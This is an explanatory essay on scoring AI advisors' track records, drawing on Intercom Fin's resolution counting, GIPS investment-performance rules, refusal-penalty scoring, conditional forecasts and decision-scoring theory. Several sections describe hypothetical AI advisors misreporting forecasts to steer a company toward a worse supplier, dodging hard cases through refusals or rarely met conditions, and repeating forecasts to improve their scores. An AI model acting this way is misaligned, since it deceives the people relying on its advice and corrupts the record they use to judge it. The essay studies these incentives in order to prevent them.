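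| An employee steps in after Fin's answer, before the customer asks for more help | Yes | Yes |

Many customers who get what they need don't say so, and counting only confirmed resolutions would miss them. But customers who give up are silent too, so assuming that silent customers are satisfied counts some failures as successes. The rule on reopened conversations catches some of these failures, but as written it applies only when a customer returns to the same conversation. A customer who phones the company instead would still count as helped. Sher describes an odder case, in which a customer asks for more help, the system asks for further information, and the customer never provides it. If an employee has joined the conversation, Intercom still marks it as resolved.

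Suppose 100 of the 250 resolutions in Intercom's example were confirmed and 150 assumed, and a third of the silent customers had given up. Fin would have helped 200 customers, and its resolution rate would be 40% instead of 50%. A company could estimate the proportion who gave up by reading a random sample of the assumed resolutions.

The charge for configured handoffs makes sense if the company wanted a handoff. For example, a company might tell Fin to collect an order number and a photo of the damage and then pass the customer to the returns team. If Fin does so, it has done its job, although the customer's problem remains. Intercom calls this an "outcome" and keeps it out of the resolution rate, so a vendor that advertised its number of outcomes would be claiming less than one that advertised resolutions. In the example log, the company could likewise count the 10 referrals as right if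 it had told its AI to refer those contracts to a human. The AI's accuracy on firm answers and referrals together would then be 38 out of 50, or 76%.

Some users object to the rule about employees who step in. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a post on Intercom's forum, bosbeest (2025) described working for a firm that makes photo equipment for theme parks, museums and event venues. When the equipment fails, the venue loses money while visitors stand in line, so the firm's staff stepped in at once if Fin gave wrong instructions. Intercom counted those conversations as resolved by Fin. During a server outage, staff answered customers immediately and found that each reply cost the firm about a dollar.

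In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reported checking four weeks of conversations. Fin had been involved in 40, and Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. By the user's count, Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of the 16. That leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%). This shows that the error can be large for a particular company, but the sample is small and comes from one dissatisfied customer with unusual equipment, so it can't show how often assumed resolutions are wrong in general.

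According to the first thread, Intercom designed the rule to stop companies from stepping in after every correct answer to avoid the fee. Its support staff suggested improving help articles and turning Fin off during outages, though one of them agreed that stepping in should count as good judgment. At an event in May 2025, Intercom announced that a reply from a company's employee would cancel the resolution. It soon retracted this, apologised for the mistake and said it was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. The rule remains in the current help pages. Another user had suggested letting employee replies cancel the charge and investigating any account that used them unusually often.

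The fear of cheating is a reason for Intercom to keep charging for these conversations, but not to call them successes. It could bill for them and still leave them out of the resolution rate.

### Which portfolios count in finance

Investment firms have a similar problem, because some of their clients' portfolios do much better than others. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, publishes the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), which are voluntary rules for calculating and presenting a firm's returns. Its *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) requires firms to group portfolios with the same strategy into a "composite" and report its average return, weighted by portfolio size. Every real, fee-paying client account that the firm manages at its own discretion must go into at least one composite. Otherwise, firms could leave out the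 accounts that did badly, as CFA Institute's *GIPS® Standards Handbook for Firms* (2020) points out.

A firm that only gave advice would have no record under the GIPS rules. They define "advisory-only assets" as those for which a firm recommends investments but has no authority to trade and no control over whether the client follows the recommendations. The firm must exclude these assets from both its composites and its total assets, though it may report their value separately. This prevents an advisor from claiming the returns of a client who followed only part of its advice. The Hulbert Financial Digest avoids the problem by calculating what a subscriber would have earned by following all of a newsletter's advice. GIPS classifies such results as "theoretical performance" and forbids firms to link past theoretical returns to actual ones.

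Under the discretion test, a firm may classify an account as non-discretionary if the client's documented restrictions significantly hinder the firm's strategy, and must then leave the account out of its composites. In one of the handbook's examples, a firm decides to use futures contracts in a strategy that invests in medium-sized companies, but some clients' guidelines don't allow futures. If the firm no longer wants to offer the strategy without futures, it treats those clients' accounts as non-discretionary from then on.

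This test resembles Intercom's new definition, since both leave out cases in which the client's own rules kept the advisor from doing its work. To prevent abuse, GIPS also requires the firm to write down its definition of discretion, apply it consistently and document its reason for each exclusion. If an account becomes non-discretionary, its earlier results stay in the record. Under Intercom's definition, the result depends more on when an employee steps in. The conversation drops out of the resolution rate if the employee steps in before Fin answers, but it can count as a success if the employee steps in just after a wrong answer.

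Portfolios that close must also stay in the record. If a client leaves, the firm keeps the account's results up to the last full measurement period in which it still had discretion. For example, if periods are monthly and the owner ends the arrangement on May 25 and tells the firm to start selling, the account counts through April. Suppose a firm has three accounts of equal size that return 8%, 6% and −10% in a year, and the owner of the third then leaves. The composite's return for that year is still about 1.3%, while the two remaining accounts averaged 7%. Similarly, the vendor of an AI advisor could overstate the advisor's accuracy by counting only current customers, because some former customers may have left over bad advice.

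### When a model changes under the same name

A fund manager who moves to a new firm usually wants to bring her record with her. GIPS lets the new firm link the old record to its own if it meets four conditions:

- It employs substantially all of the people who made the investment decisions.
- The decision-making process remains substantially intact and independent.
- It has the records to support the past performance.
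- There is no break between the old record and the new one.

If there is a break but the firm meets the other conditions, it may show both records separately. The new firm must also have records for the whole composite, so the manager can't bring only her best accounts.

GIPS is more lenient about changes within a firm because, under GIPS, a record belongs to the firm, not to any individual. If the only manager of a strategy leaves and her successor follows the same strategy, the firm must continue the record. If the change in staff or process amounts to a new investment strategy, the firm must start a new record with no history.

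Under the portability test, an updated model should not keep the old one's record. The model is the decision-maker, so replacing it fails the first condition even if the vendor keeps the same instructions and documents. The vendor could still use the second rule to argue for keeping the record, since the company, the product and the task are the same.

The portability test is the better guide here. At an investment firm, a research department and an established process can limit how much a new manager changes, but a vendor that replaces its model replaces most of what produces the advice. Suppose the old version was right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one in 12 of its first 20. The linked record is 92 out of 120, or 77%, which looks almost unchanged from 80%. The new version's own accuracy is only 60%. If it were as good as the old one, it would get 12 or fewer of 20 cases right only about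 3% of the time.

An update that won't affect the AI's advice on contracts, such as correcting a phone number in its instructions, doesn't need a new record. When an update's effect is less clear, the vendor could give both versions the same 100 past questions. If they give the same advice on 98, the record can reasonably continue, but if they differ on 30, it should start again. The new version's answers to these questions shouldn't go into the record, because they are theoretical performance in GIPS terms and the new model may have learned from its training data how some of the cases turned out.

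Starting a new record for each version makes the records short, so their accuracy figures are less reliable. For an advisor that is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy, a measure of how much the figure varies by chance, is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 cases. If the vendor replaces the model every three months and each version handles 25 cases, each version's standard error is about 9.2 points. A possible compromise, based on the rule for broken records, is for the vendor to show each version's results separately and let buyers decide how much weight to give the older ones.

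### Scoring refusals

An advisor can raise its recorded accuracy by refusing hard questions if the record leaves refusals out. If the record counts refusals as wrong answers, the advisor might as well guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests of language models widely encourage this kind of guessing. When a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten well-known tests the paper examines give "I don't know" no credit.

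The paper proposes choosing a confidence level $t$ and telling the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p(1-t) - (1-p)t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when $p$ is greater than $t$ and negative when $p$ is smaller, so the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper says 2, but its formula gives 3). If the model has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score from answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. If it has a 60% chance, the expected score is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, and the model should respond "I don't know".

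The SimpleQA Verified score also discourages some guesses, but its threshold is half the model's own score, so it varies by model. Under the rule above, the tester chooses $t$ based on how serious a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule but multiplies every score by $1-t$, so at $t = 0.85$ a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. The paper also notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate.

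OpenAI's paper recommends stating the confidence threshold $t$ in the question, as some school exams do when they announce a penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model would do better under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so neither would be better in general. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests products that look up documents before answering, and doesn't tell them about the scoring. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. This shows a buyer how each product behaves as sold, but not whether a product that answered too often would have held back if asked to.

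AA-Omniscience is a current test of factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and business that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced it to measure both what models know and whether they decline to answer when they don't know. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, the net score runs from −100 to 100. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, and refusals carry no penalty, so the scoring corresponds to $t = 0.5$. When the original test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best model on the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, scores 67, even though the company has removed questions that had become too easy.

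Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of all questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that aren't correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. The lowest rate is 4%, for a version of Gemini 4, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B is close to that at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model could get 0% by refusing every question. A model that answered every question and got 99% right would have a rate of 100%.

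For the 40 firm answers and 10 referrals in the example log, the AI's total score under OpenAI's rule is

$$28 - 12 \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The total is 16 at $t = 0.5$, 0 at $t = 0.7$ and −80 at $t = 0.9$. A company that needs 90% confidence before it signs a contract would have been better off if the AI had referred all 50 questions to a human.

The referrals add nothing to the total, so the company can't change the total by leaving them out. The AI can't gain from blind guessing either. If it had answered those 10 questions and got 4 right, its accuracy over the 50 cases would have risen from 56% to 64%, but its score at $t = 0.5$ would have fallen from 16 to 14.

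## Scoring conditional advice

Some advice depends on an event, such as "sign if the audit is clean". Other advice depends on what the decision-maker does, such as "if you sign, there is a 70% chance that the supplier will perform well". In both cases, if the condition is not met, a scorer may have no outcome to compare with the advice. An advisor has no control over the audit, but it can influence whether the company signs, and therefore which of its forecasts can be checked.

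### Advice that depends on an event

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, lets users link two yes-or-no questions into a "conditional pair". Forecasters give one probability for the second question if the answer to the first is yes, and another if it is no. Once the first question has an answer, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition failed. It scores the other forecast normally.

One conditional pair in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) asked whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below \$1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing had more than 5% of the market in March 2024, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing's share is 5% or less and Alphabet's value still falls below \$1 trillion, the 44% forecast has a Brier loss of $(0.44-1)^2 = 0.31$, while the 56% forecast is not scored because its condition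 was not met. A 99% forecast in its place would not be scored either.

Annulling forecasts whose conditions fail doesn't give the forecaster a reason to write 99%, because the forecaster doesn't know in advance which conditions will fail. If a condition has a 10% chance of being met, annulment divides the expected loss of every possible report by ten, so the honest report still has the lowest expected loss and the Brier loss remains proper. But annulment leaves fewer forecasts to score. If conditions are met one time in ten, it takes about 1,000 forecasts to get 100 scored entries.

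In the example log, the condition was met in 6 of the 15 conditional cases, and the AI was right in 4 of them. If the company follows Metaculus's rule, the AI's conditional advice has an accuracy of 67% and a coverage of 40%. Six cases are too few to show much, since someone tossing a coin would get 4 or more right 34% of the time. Adding these six cases to the 40 firm answers leaves the AI's overall accuracy at 70% (32 out of 46), which doesn't show that the company had no advice for its situation in the other nine cases.

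An advisor could keep difficult cases out of its record by attaching a condition that is rarely met, much as it could by refusing to answer. The company could avoid this by also asking what to do if the condition isn't met, as in "sign if the audit is clean, otherwise decline", so that part of the advice applies whatever the audit finds.

### Excuses after a failed forecast

Someone also has to decide whether the condition was met. Metaculus leaves a question unscored in two cases. It resolves the question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It annuls the question if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them, or if events overturn one of the question's assumptions. An audit that finds one minor fault is a reason to annul, because we know what the auditors found but not whether the advisor would have called the audit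 clean.

Metaculus advises question writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails, and warns against questions that can realistically only resolve as "yes" or be annulled. Vague conditional advice often has this defect. An AI might say that a supplier "will do well if you manage the relationship properly." If the supplier does well, the prediction counts as correct. If the supplier does badly, the AI's vendor can argue that the company managed the relationship poorly, so the condition failed and there is nothing to score.

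Experts make arguments like this even when they have no product to sell. The political scientist Philip Tetlock collected conditional forecasts about world politics from experts and went back to them after events had tested the forecasts. Many of those who had been wrong defended their reasoning. Some said the conditions had never really been met. Others said that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it was still going to happen. Specialists who had thought in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power were especially likely to believe that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

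Any of these defenses can be correct, but they deserve suspicion because experts use them selectively. Experts whose forecasts came true were much less inclined to say that they had almost been wrong. The table shows how selective excuses could affect the 15 conditional cases in the example log.

| Rule for conditional advice | Right | Scored entries | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annul the 9 cases where the condition was not met | 4 | 6 | 67% |
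| Also excuse one of the two failures | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Also excuse both failures | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Count every unmet condition as wrong | 4 | 15 | 27% |

Suppose the vendor gets one failure excused because the audit had a minor fault. If two of the four successes also followed audits with minor faults, the company would have to remove them too to be consistent, leaving 2 right out of 3, or 67% accuracy again. Staying consistent is easier if the person who decides whether each audit was clean doesn't know how the supplier performed.

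The last row of the table is too harsh, because an advisor that says "sign if the audit is clean" has made no mistake when the audit turns out badly.

### Forecasts that decide which action is taken

Annulment works for Bing's market share because forecasters can't affect it. It can fail badly when the condition is the decision-maker's own choice.

Suppose a company must sign with supplier A or B. Its AI advisor believes A has a 70% chance of performing well and B a 5% chance. The company will choose whichever supplier the AI rates higher. Unlike the company in the example log, it has no registry of suppliers' deliveries, so it will find out only how the chosen supplier performs. It scores the forecast for that supplier by its Brier loss and annuls the other forecast.

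| The AI's report | Supplier chosen | AI's expected Brier loss | Chance of good performance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Honest: A 70%, B 5% | A | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 70% |
| False: A 4%, B 5% | B | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 5% |

The AI reduces its expected loss by more than three quarters by steering the company toward B, a supplier that will almost certainly perform badly. Its record will also look excellent, because it said B would probably perform badly and B probably will. Its forecast for A was wrong by 66 percentage points, but the company never tests that forecast.

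The Brier loss rewards the AI for predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. If A had a 95% chance of performing well and B a 50% chance, the AI would do best by being honest, because A would be both the better supplier and the more predictable one. The AI has an incentive to steer toward the worse option when that option is more predictable. This is always the case when both options are more likely to fail than succeed, because the worse one is then closer to certain failure.

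This can happen without the AI system planning it. If a vendor tests several versions of an advisor on live decisions and keeps the one with the lowest Brier loss, the vendor may select a version that underrates promising but uncertain options.

### Why a better formula is not enough

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied this problem for a decision-maker who wants the action with the highest reported chance of success. Their main negative result, as Chen and Kash (2011) describe it in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, is that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision-maker uses a deterministic rule, meaning one with no randomness. A scoring rule is proper if no report gives the forecaster a better expected score than the truth, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

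In the supplier example, suppose the AI honestly reports 70% for A but reports 30% for B when it believes the chance is 5%. The company still chooses A, and B's performance stays unknown. The company can't penalize the false forecast for B, whatever formula it applies to A's performance, without also making the score depend on numbers it can't check.

Othman and Sandholm did find a rule that removes the incentive to steer. In Chen and Kash's notation, a forecaster who reports $p$ for the chosen action scores $2p - p^2$ if it succeeds and $-p^2$ if it fails. This is the same as giving the forecaster one point for a success and then subtracting the Brier loss. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

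$$q - \left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right] = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster does best by getting the decision maker to choose the action with the highest $q$ and by reporting that $q$ accurately. In the example, the AI's expected score is 0.49 if it reports honestly and only 0.0025 if it steers the company to B.

This works well for paying an advisor when the outcome is simply success or failure, but it has two weaknesses as a track record. The forecast for B is still untested, and the score depends heavily on how good the options were. An honest advisor would average 0.64 if each client's best supplier had an 80% chance of performing well, but 0.04 if that chance were 20%.

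### Giving every action a chance

Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper score always exists if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The simplest version divides the usual score by the chance that the decision-maker had of taking the action it took. If $D_i$ is the chance of choosing action $i$, $p_i$ the forecast for it and $y_i$ its result, then the expected loss is

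$$\sum_i D_i \times \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-y_i)^2\right]}{D_i} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[(p_i-y_i)^2\right].$$

The AI's report still affects each $D_i$, but the choice probabilities cancel. The AI's expected loss is the same as if the company could test every forecast, so the AI gains nothing by influencing the choice.

Suppose the company signs with the higher-rated supplier 90% of the time and with the other one 10% of the time, using a random number to decide.

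| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of choosing A | 90% | 10% |
| Expected Brier loss on A if chosen | 0.21 | 0.6456 |
| The same, divided by the chance of choosing A | 0.233 | 6.456 |
| A's contribution to the total | 0.21 | 0.6456 |
| B's contribution to the total | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Total expected loss | 0.2575 | 0.6931 |

The loss on A under the false report is $(0.7-0.04)^2 + 0.21 = 0.6456$. The company now chooses A only 10% of the time, so it multiplies that loss by ten whenever it does choose A. Lying about A makes a test of A less likely but raises the penalty by the same proportion, so the false report has a total loss of about 0.693, compared with 0.2575 for the truthful report.

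In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) later derived Chen and Kash's result from a general theorem about truthful reporting. They note that standard results on scoring rules don't apply directly, because the expert reports a separate probability distribution for each action and the decision-maker can sample from only one.

### The price of taking the worse action

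To get honest forecasts, the company sometimes has to sign with the supplier it expects to fail. In the example, signing with B 10% of the time lowers the company's chance of getting a good supplier from 70% to 63.5%. If B had a 65% chance of performing well, the drop would be only half a percentage point, so the method is easiest to justify when the options are close or the stakes are low.

The company could get a good supplier more often by choosing the lower-rated one only 1% of the time, which gives it a 69.35% chance of a good supplier. But it would then divide the losses from those rare choices by 0.01. An AI that always makes the false report gets a loss of $0.9216 / 0.01$, or about 92, when the company chooses A and A performs well, which happens in only 0.7% of decisions. About half of all records covering 100 such decisions would contain no loss of this size, and in those records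 the dishonest AI would usually look better than an honest one. The score is right on average, but a company might need thousands of decisions before it could rely on the average. Chen and Kash's proof also assumes that the expert cares only about its expected score and not about how much the score varies.

The company also has to follow through on the random choice. A manager who has just heard that a supplier has a 5% chance of performing well will be reluctant to sign with it just because it was picked at random. If the advisor expects her to back out, the incentive disappears. Doctors can randomise patients in a trial when they don't know which treatment is better, but here the advisor has just told the manager which option is better.

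### Advisors with a stake in the decision

In the supplier example, the AI's only incentive is its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an expert who also benefits from a particular decision. A mayor has to hold a ceremony in either the park or a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if the mayor books it.

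Suppose the mayor will book the hall if the forecaster reports at least a 40% chance of rain. The forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and a booking is worth 0.2 to her on the same scale as the Brier loss. An honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 40% raises the expected loss to 0.22, but the booking reduces her net loss to 0.02.

Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, a payment that makes a proper score when added to the expert's reward from the decision. Here, the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra 0.2 whenever the ceremony is in the park. An honest report then has a net loss of 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the false one, so the forecaster has no reason to lie.

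The mayor needs to know how much the forecaster stands to gain from a booking. If a booking is worth 0.25 to her and the mayor compensates her only 0.2, she keeps a stake of 0.05 in the hall. Misreporting by $d$ adds $d^2$ to her expected Brier loss, so she will never shade her forecast by more than $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22 percentage points. If the mayor made the payments for accuracy ten times as large, the limit would fall to about 7 points. Boutilier proves general bounds of this kind and shows that the score needs to penalize errors sharply only near the thresholds where the decision would change.

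The same rule could correct for the commissions an AI vendor earns from some suppliers, provided the vendor disclosed them. The rule doesn't solve the problem of unseen outcomes, though, because a company that signs with A doesn't learn how B would have performed, whereas the mayor learns whether it rained no matter where the ceremony is held.

### Using more than one advisor

A company might hope that other advisors would correct a misleading forecast. Whether they do depends on how it pays them. In a decision market, traders take turns to change a shared forecast for each action, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the market gives action A an 80% chance of success and action B a 30% chance. A trader believes that the true figures are 80% and 75%. If she corrects B to 75%, the decision-maker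 still chooses A, whose forecast she didn't change, and she earns nothing. If she puts B at 81%, the decision-maker chooses B, and her expected payment is

$$(0.75-0.30)^2 - (0.75-0.81)^2 \approx 0.20.$$

(The paper gives about 0.15, but its scoring rule gives 0.20.) Later traders who share her beliefs gain nothing by correcting the forecast.

Randomness alone doesn't fix the market either. In another of Chen and Kash's examples, the decision-maker chooses each action with probability proportional to its forecast and uses a score that is strictly proper for a single expert. The market's forecasts are 80% and 70%, and a trader who agrees with both still does best by changing them to 75%, which removes the information the decision-maker needed.

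Dividing each trader's ordinary proper score by the chance of the chosen action works, because the choice probabilities then cancel for both the new forecast and the one it replaced. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this with simulated agents that learned from their scores. A decision-maker picked one of two urns, each either good or bad, and each agent received a private clue about them. When every urn had some chance of being chosen, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the decision-maker always took the urn with the best forecast, the agents learned to manipulate the choice. Even then, the decisions were often surprisingly good, which suggests that steering doesn't always do as much damage as in the two-supplier example.

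In 2025, Rubi Hudson proposed a method that needs no randomness, and *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) builds on it. Two advisors with the same beliefs each give a forecast for every action. The decision-maker takes the action with the most favorable forecast from either advisor, and each advisor's final score is its own accuracy score minus the other's. With the Brier loss, where lower is better, the final score is the other advisor's loss minus its own.

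If both advisors honestly report 70% for supplier A and 5% for B, the company chooses A and both score 0. If one of them instead reports 4% for A to steer the company to B, the company still chooses A because the other advisor reported 70%, and the dishonest advisor's expected score is $0.21 - 0.6456 = -0.4356$. The dishonest advisor could get B chosen by reporting 80% for B, but B would probably fail, and the advisor's expected score would be $-(0.8-0.05)^2 = -0.5625$. If both advisors report 4% for A, they both score 0, but either one could raise its expected score by 0.4356 by reporting 70% instead.

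An equilibrium is a situation where neither advisor can gain by changing its own report. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and both advisors have a strict incentive to be honest about that action. They have no incentive either to lie or to be accurate about the other actions.

The guarantee depends on the advisors having the same beliefs. Two copies of one AI model would meet this condition, but they would also share its mistakes. If both wrongly believe that B has a 5% chance, neither will suggest trying it. A joint score also doesn't work as a public track record. Two equally accurate advisors average 0 against each other however accurate they are, so a buyer would still need a separate measure of accuracy.

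### Choosing which outcomes to forecast

All these methods assume that the decision-maker has asked about the right outcomes. Hudson and colleagues show that even an honest forecast can lead to the wrong choice if it groups outcomes too broadly. In their example, a company can keep its old software or deploy a new version. It values exceeding its target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The probabilities of these results, in the same order, are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% with the old software, and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% with the new version.

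When a forecast combines several outcomes, the company assumes that each is equally likely and uses their average value.

| Outcomes in the forecast | Expected value, old | Expected value, new | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Target reached; minor failure; major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Target reached; any failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |

Suppose an advisor truthfully tells a company that the old software has a 70% chance of reaching its target and the new version has a 75% chance, but hides that most of the new version's failures would be major. The company then makes the worse choice. A Brier loss based on whether the software reached its target would never reveal the omission.

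Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably make one advisor choose the right grouping for every decision-maker. Sometimes no detail would change the decision, so the score would have to favor the forecast without any. The advisor could then leave out detail even when it matters, and the decision-maker wouldn't know what was missing.

Their "second opinion mechanism" again uses two advisors. The first proposes a grouping, and the second can repeat it or split it further. The first scores higher for a simpler grouping, but if the second's extra detail changes the decision, the first takes a large penalty and the second gains the same amount. In the software example, suppose the simplicity score is 1 for a single group, 2/3 for two groups, 1/3 for three and 0 for all four outcomes. If the first advisor offers only "target reached" and "any failure", the second can split the failures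 into minor and major, which switches the decision back to the old software. Under the paper's formula, the first advisor then scores −3 and the second 3. If the first offers three groups, no further split changes the decision, so the second does best by repeating them and the first scores 1/3. In equilibrium, the first advisor gives the simplest grouping for which no extra detail would change the decision.

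A variant lets the first advisor reply and avoid the penalty if it can add detail that reverses the change. This is useful for a decision-maker who wants only enough information to make the right choice and doesn't mind if a partial explanation could have supported a different one.

Hudson and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to propose tests that would help another model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose the better of two computer programs without seeing the code. A simple request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity could cut this to just under 2, but Sonnet then made more mistakes. Prompts that explained the second-opinion or rebuttal rules led to fewer tests and more accurate choices than the ordinary prompts. The models played only the first turn and never faced a challenge, so the improvement came from asking them to anticipate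 one.

The researchers then trained eight open models with rewards based on the second opinion rules. Six learned to propose fewer tests, and only one of the eight became significantly less accurate. These experiments support the part of the method that selects relevant information. They provide weaker evidence about whether AI advisors would forecast untaken actions honestly, because a program's test results are available whichever program the judge prefers, while a rejected supplier's performance usually can't be observed.

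## Revised advice and the choice of which version to score

When an AI advisor revises its advice, a company keeping the advisor's track record could score the first version, the last version, or the version in force when the company acted. It could also score the version that was current at a fixed time before the outcome, such as 30 days, or average the scores over the whole period.

These rules can give very different results for the same forecast. Suppose the AI forecasts whether a supplier will go bankrupt within 100 days. Its estimate stays at 30% for the first 90 days and at 95% for the last 10, and the supplier goes bankrupt on the last day.

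| Rule | Forecast scored | Brier loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| First version | 30% | 0.49 |
| Last version | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Version in force when the company acted, on day 60 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Lead time of 30 days | 30% | 0.49 |
| Lead time of 5 days | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Average over the 100 days | Both | 0.441 |

The time average weights each forecast by how long it stood, so the loss is $0.9 \times 0.49 + 0.1 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.441$.

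Scoring the first version rewards an advisor for judging well with little information. But it gives the advisor no reason to correct a mistake, and an advisor that can choose when to answer may wait until the outcome is nearly clear. Scoring the last version rewards corrections however late they come. A company that signed on day 60 would see the advisor get a nearly perfect score for a warning that came a month too late. Scoring the version in force on day 60 counts the advice the company relied on, but it makes the AI's score depend on when the company signed. If the company had waited until day 95, the same forecasts would have received a loss of 0.0025.

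If the score is a plain average of all versions, regardless of how long each one stood, an AI can easily improve it by repeating a forecast. With two versions, the average loss is 0.246. If the AI repeats its 95% forecast on each of the last ten days and every repeat counts as a version, the average loss falls to 0.047.

Some of the difference in score between first and last versions has nothing to do with skill. Suppose important news always arrives on day 90 and moves the AI's forecast from 30% to either 95% or 5%. If its stated probabilities are accurate, its expected loss is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ on the first version and $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ on the last. A vendor that publishes last-version scores will therefore look much better than an equally good rival that publishes first-version scores.

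### A sepsis model that follows the doctors

The Epic sepsis model, part of the health-records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals, updates its estimate of a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes throughout their stay. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's medical center. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%.

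For each hospitalization, the researchers took the model's highest score before a cutoff. They then used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well these scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

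| Forecasts included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All forecasts up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as a sign of treatment. Of the patients the model flagged before any such order, 5% had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% among all patients, so a flag was almost no help to doctors in identifying sepsis.

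Late forecasts can look accurate because the data already reflect doctors' suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture and antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. These orders go into the patient's health record, and the model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because the doctor already suspects sepsis. If the patient meets the criteria an hour later, the usual evaluation counts the high score as an early warning. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

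Earlier forecasts are also harder to make, because the model has less data. Kamran and colleagues tested a simple comparison model that didn't use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before treatment, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. This suggests that the harder task could account for more than half of the Epic model's decline, and that the model's reliance on doctors' behavior explains some of the rest.

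Using each patient's highest score also affects the results. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, against 86 hours for the others, so they had about three times as many chances to get a high score before discharge. If the scores were independent random numbers generated every 20 minutes, a 268-hour stay would have a higher maximum than an 86-hour stay about 76% of the time. The Epic model's successive scores are not independent, so the effect on its 0.87 is probably smaller. At the earlier cutoffs, using the highest score may instead have lowered the model's results, because half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about 5 hours, while patients who never met them could keep accumulating scores.

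Becker's Hospital Review misreported the 0.87 as the model having "correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time". At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of sepsis cases even with every forecast included, and 84% of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis.

The problem may have started when Epic developed the model. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened. A model trained with that definition learns to recognize the cases that clinicians recognize. In an earlier evaluation that used a definition closer to official ones, Michigan researchers found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

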